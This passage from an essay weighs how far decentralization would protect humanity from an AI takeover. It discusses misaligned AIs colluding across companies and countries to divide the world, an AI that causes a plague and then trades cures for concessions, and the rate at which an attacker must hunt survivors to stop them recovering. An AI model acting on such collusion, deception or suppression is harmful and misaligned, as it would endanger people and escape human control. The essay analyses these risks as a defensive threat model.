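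Karnofsky gives little weight to a balance of power among companies or countries, because AIs that share a dislike of human control could work together across all of them. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, raised the same worry in the discussion of Buterin's essay, saying that even if an army gave each unit a different AI, the AIs might all be misaligned and agree to divide the world.

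Davidson asked why no AI would side with people. One defector could expose the rest, and people can make believable promises through courts and contracts, while AIs that plan to seize power by lying have little reason to trust each other. Finnveden supports offering deals to AIs but doesn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover. He doubts that people would offer enough, and thinks they might not be able to tell which AI was telling the truth. The argument from shared systems is therefore stronger for a world with two or three similar models than for one with many different models, but having many models only partly solves the problem.

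### Outside help after a worldwide attack

A worldwide attack would leave no undamaged neighbour to help, but it would not necessarily damage everything equally. Biological weapons leave power stations and libraries standing, while an attack on computers leaves farms and people. Survivors would inherit whatever the attack was not designed to destroy, much as Europeans inherited what the Black Death left intact.

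An AI could also take the place of the neighbour. Survivors could use a model stored on a disconnected computer to learn how to purify water or repair a generator. This would help with instructions, one of the five things regrowth requires, but not with materials or skilled hands. The computer would need electricity, and the survivors would need some reason to trust the model.

That trust could be dangerous. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* recounts a story by Yudkowsky and Soares in which people fall ill in large numbers and turn to the AI for cures, without knowing that it caused the illness. The outside help then comes from the attacker, which can decide who recovers and what they have to hand over in return. Kraus finds parts of the story implausible because nobody in it suspects an AI, even after years of plague. People who had already seen AI agents break into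 computers would probably suspect one sooner.

### Three degrees of attacker

The argument against decentralization is weakest for an attacker that is fast but partial, and strongest for one that strikes comprehensively and then stays.

| Kind of resilience | Fast but partial attack | Comprehensive single blow | Comprehensive blow and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, connected spares | Hold unless one flaw or one signal reaches them all | Fail | Fail |
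| Hidden, disconnected or differently built spares | Mostly hold | A few may hold | Fail as the attacker finds them |
| Adaptation and local cooperation | Hold | Hold wherever people survive | Hold only in small groups that avoid attention |
| Regenerative capacity | Holds | Holds slowly, if enough people and skills survive | Holds only if survivors rebuild faster than the attacker finds them |

Suppose the world has 10,000 groups able to organize resistance, and their number doubles every two years when nobody interferes. If a fast attack destroys half of them, they need two years to recover. If a comprehensive attack spares only 1%, the remaining 100 groups need about 13 years.

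If the attacker keeps hunting the survivors, the number of groups depends on the share it destroys each year. Groups that double every two years grow by about 41% a year. If the attacker destroys a quarter of them each year, they still increase by 6% a year. If it destroys 30%, they slowly decline, and if it destroys half, only about one group is left after 13 years. An attacker that destroyed 99% of the groups in a day could therefore prevent a recovery by destroying about 30% of the remaining groups each year.

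There is most evidence for attacks that are fast but partial, and decentralized societies have good defences against them. AI makes such attacks faster, as in Iran, and the PHP flaws show how a single weakness could make one much broader. Governments and companies can reduce that danger by using a variety of software and keeping some systems offline, and they can test these measures in peacetime.

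A comprehensive attack on humanity has no precedent. If one killed most people and the attacker then stopped, the species would probably survive, but advanced industry might not return for generations. If it destroyed industry but spared people, they could organize immediately but would have little to fight with. In either case, decentralization would preserve a great deal, but not the ability to resist another attack soon afterwards.

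Decentralization helps against suppression mainly by making survivors hard to find. They could stay in small groups, avoid radio and postpone visible rebuilding, but they would then regrow more slowly, and fewer losses would be enough to make their numbers fall. They might also outlast an AI that still relied on chips and power lines that people had built, because its machines would wear out while the survivors had children. An AI with its own mines, factories and power stations could replace worn-out machines and keep searching.
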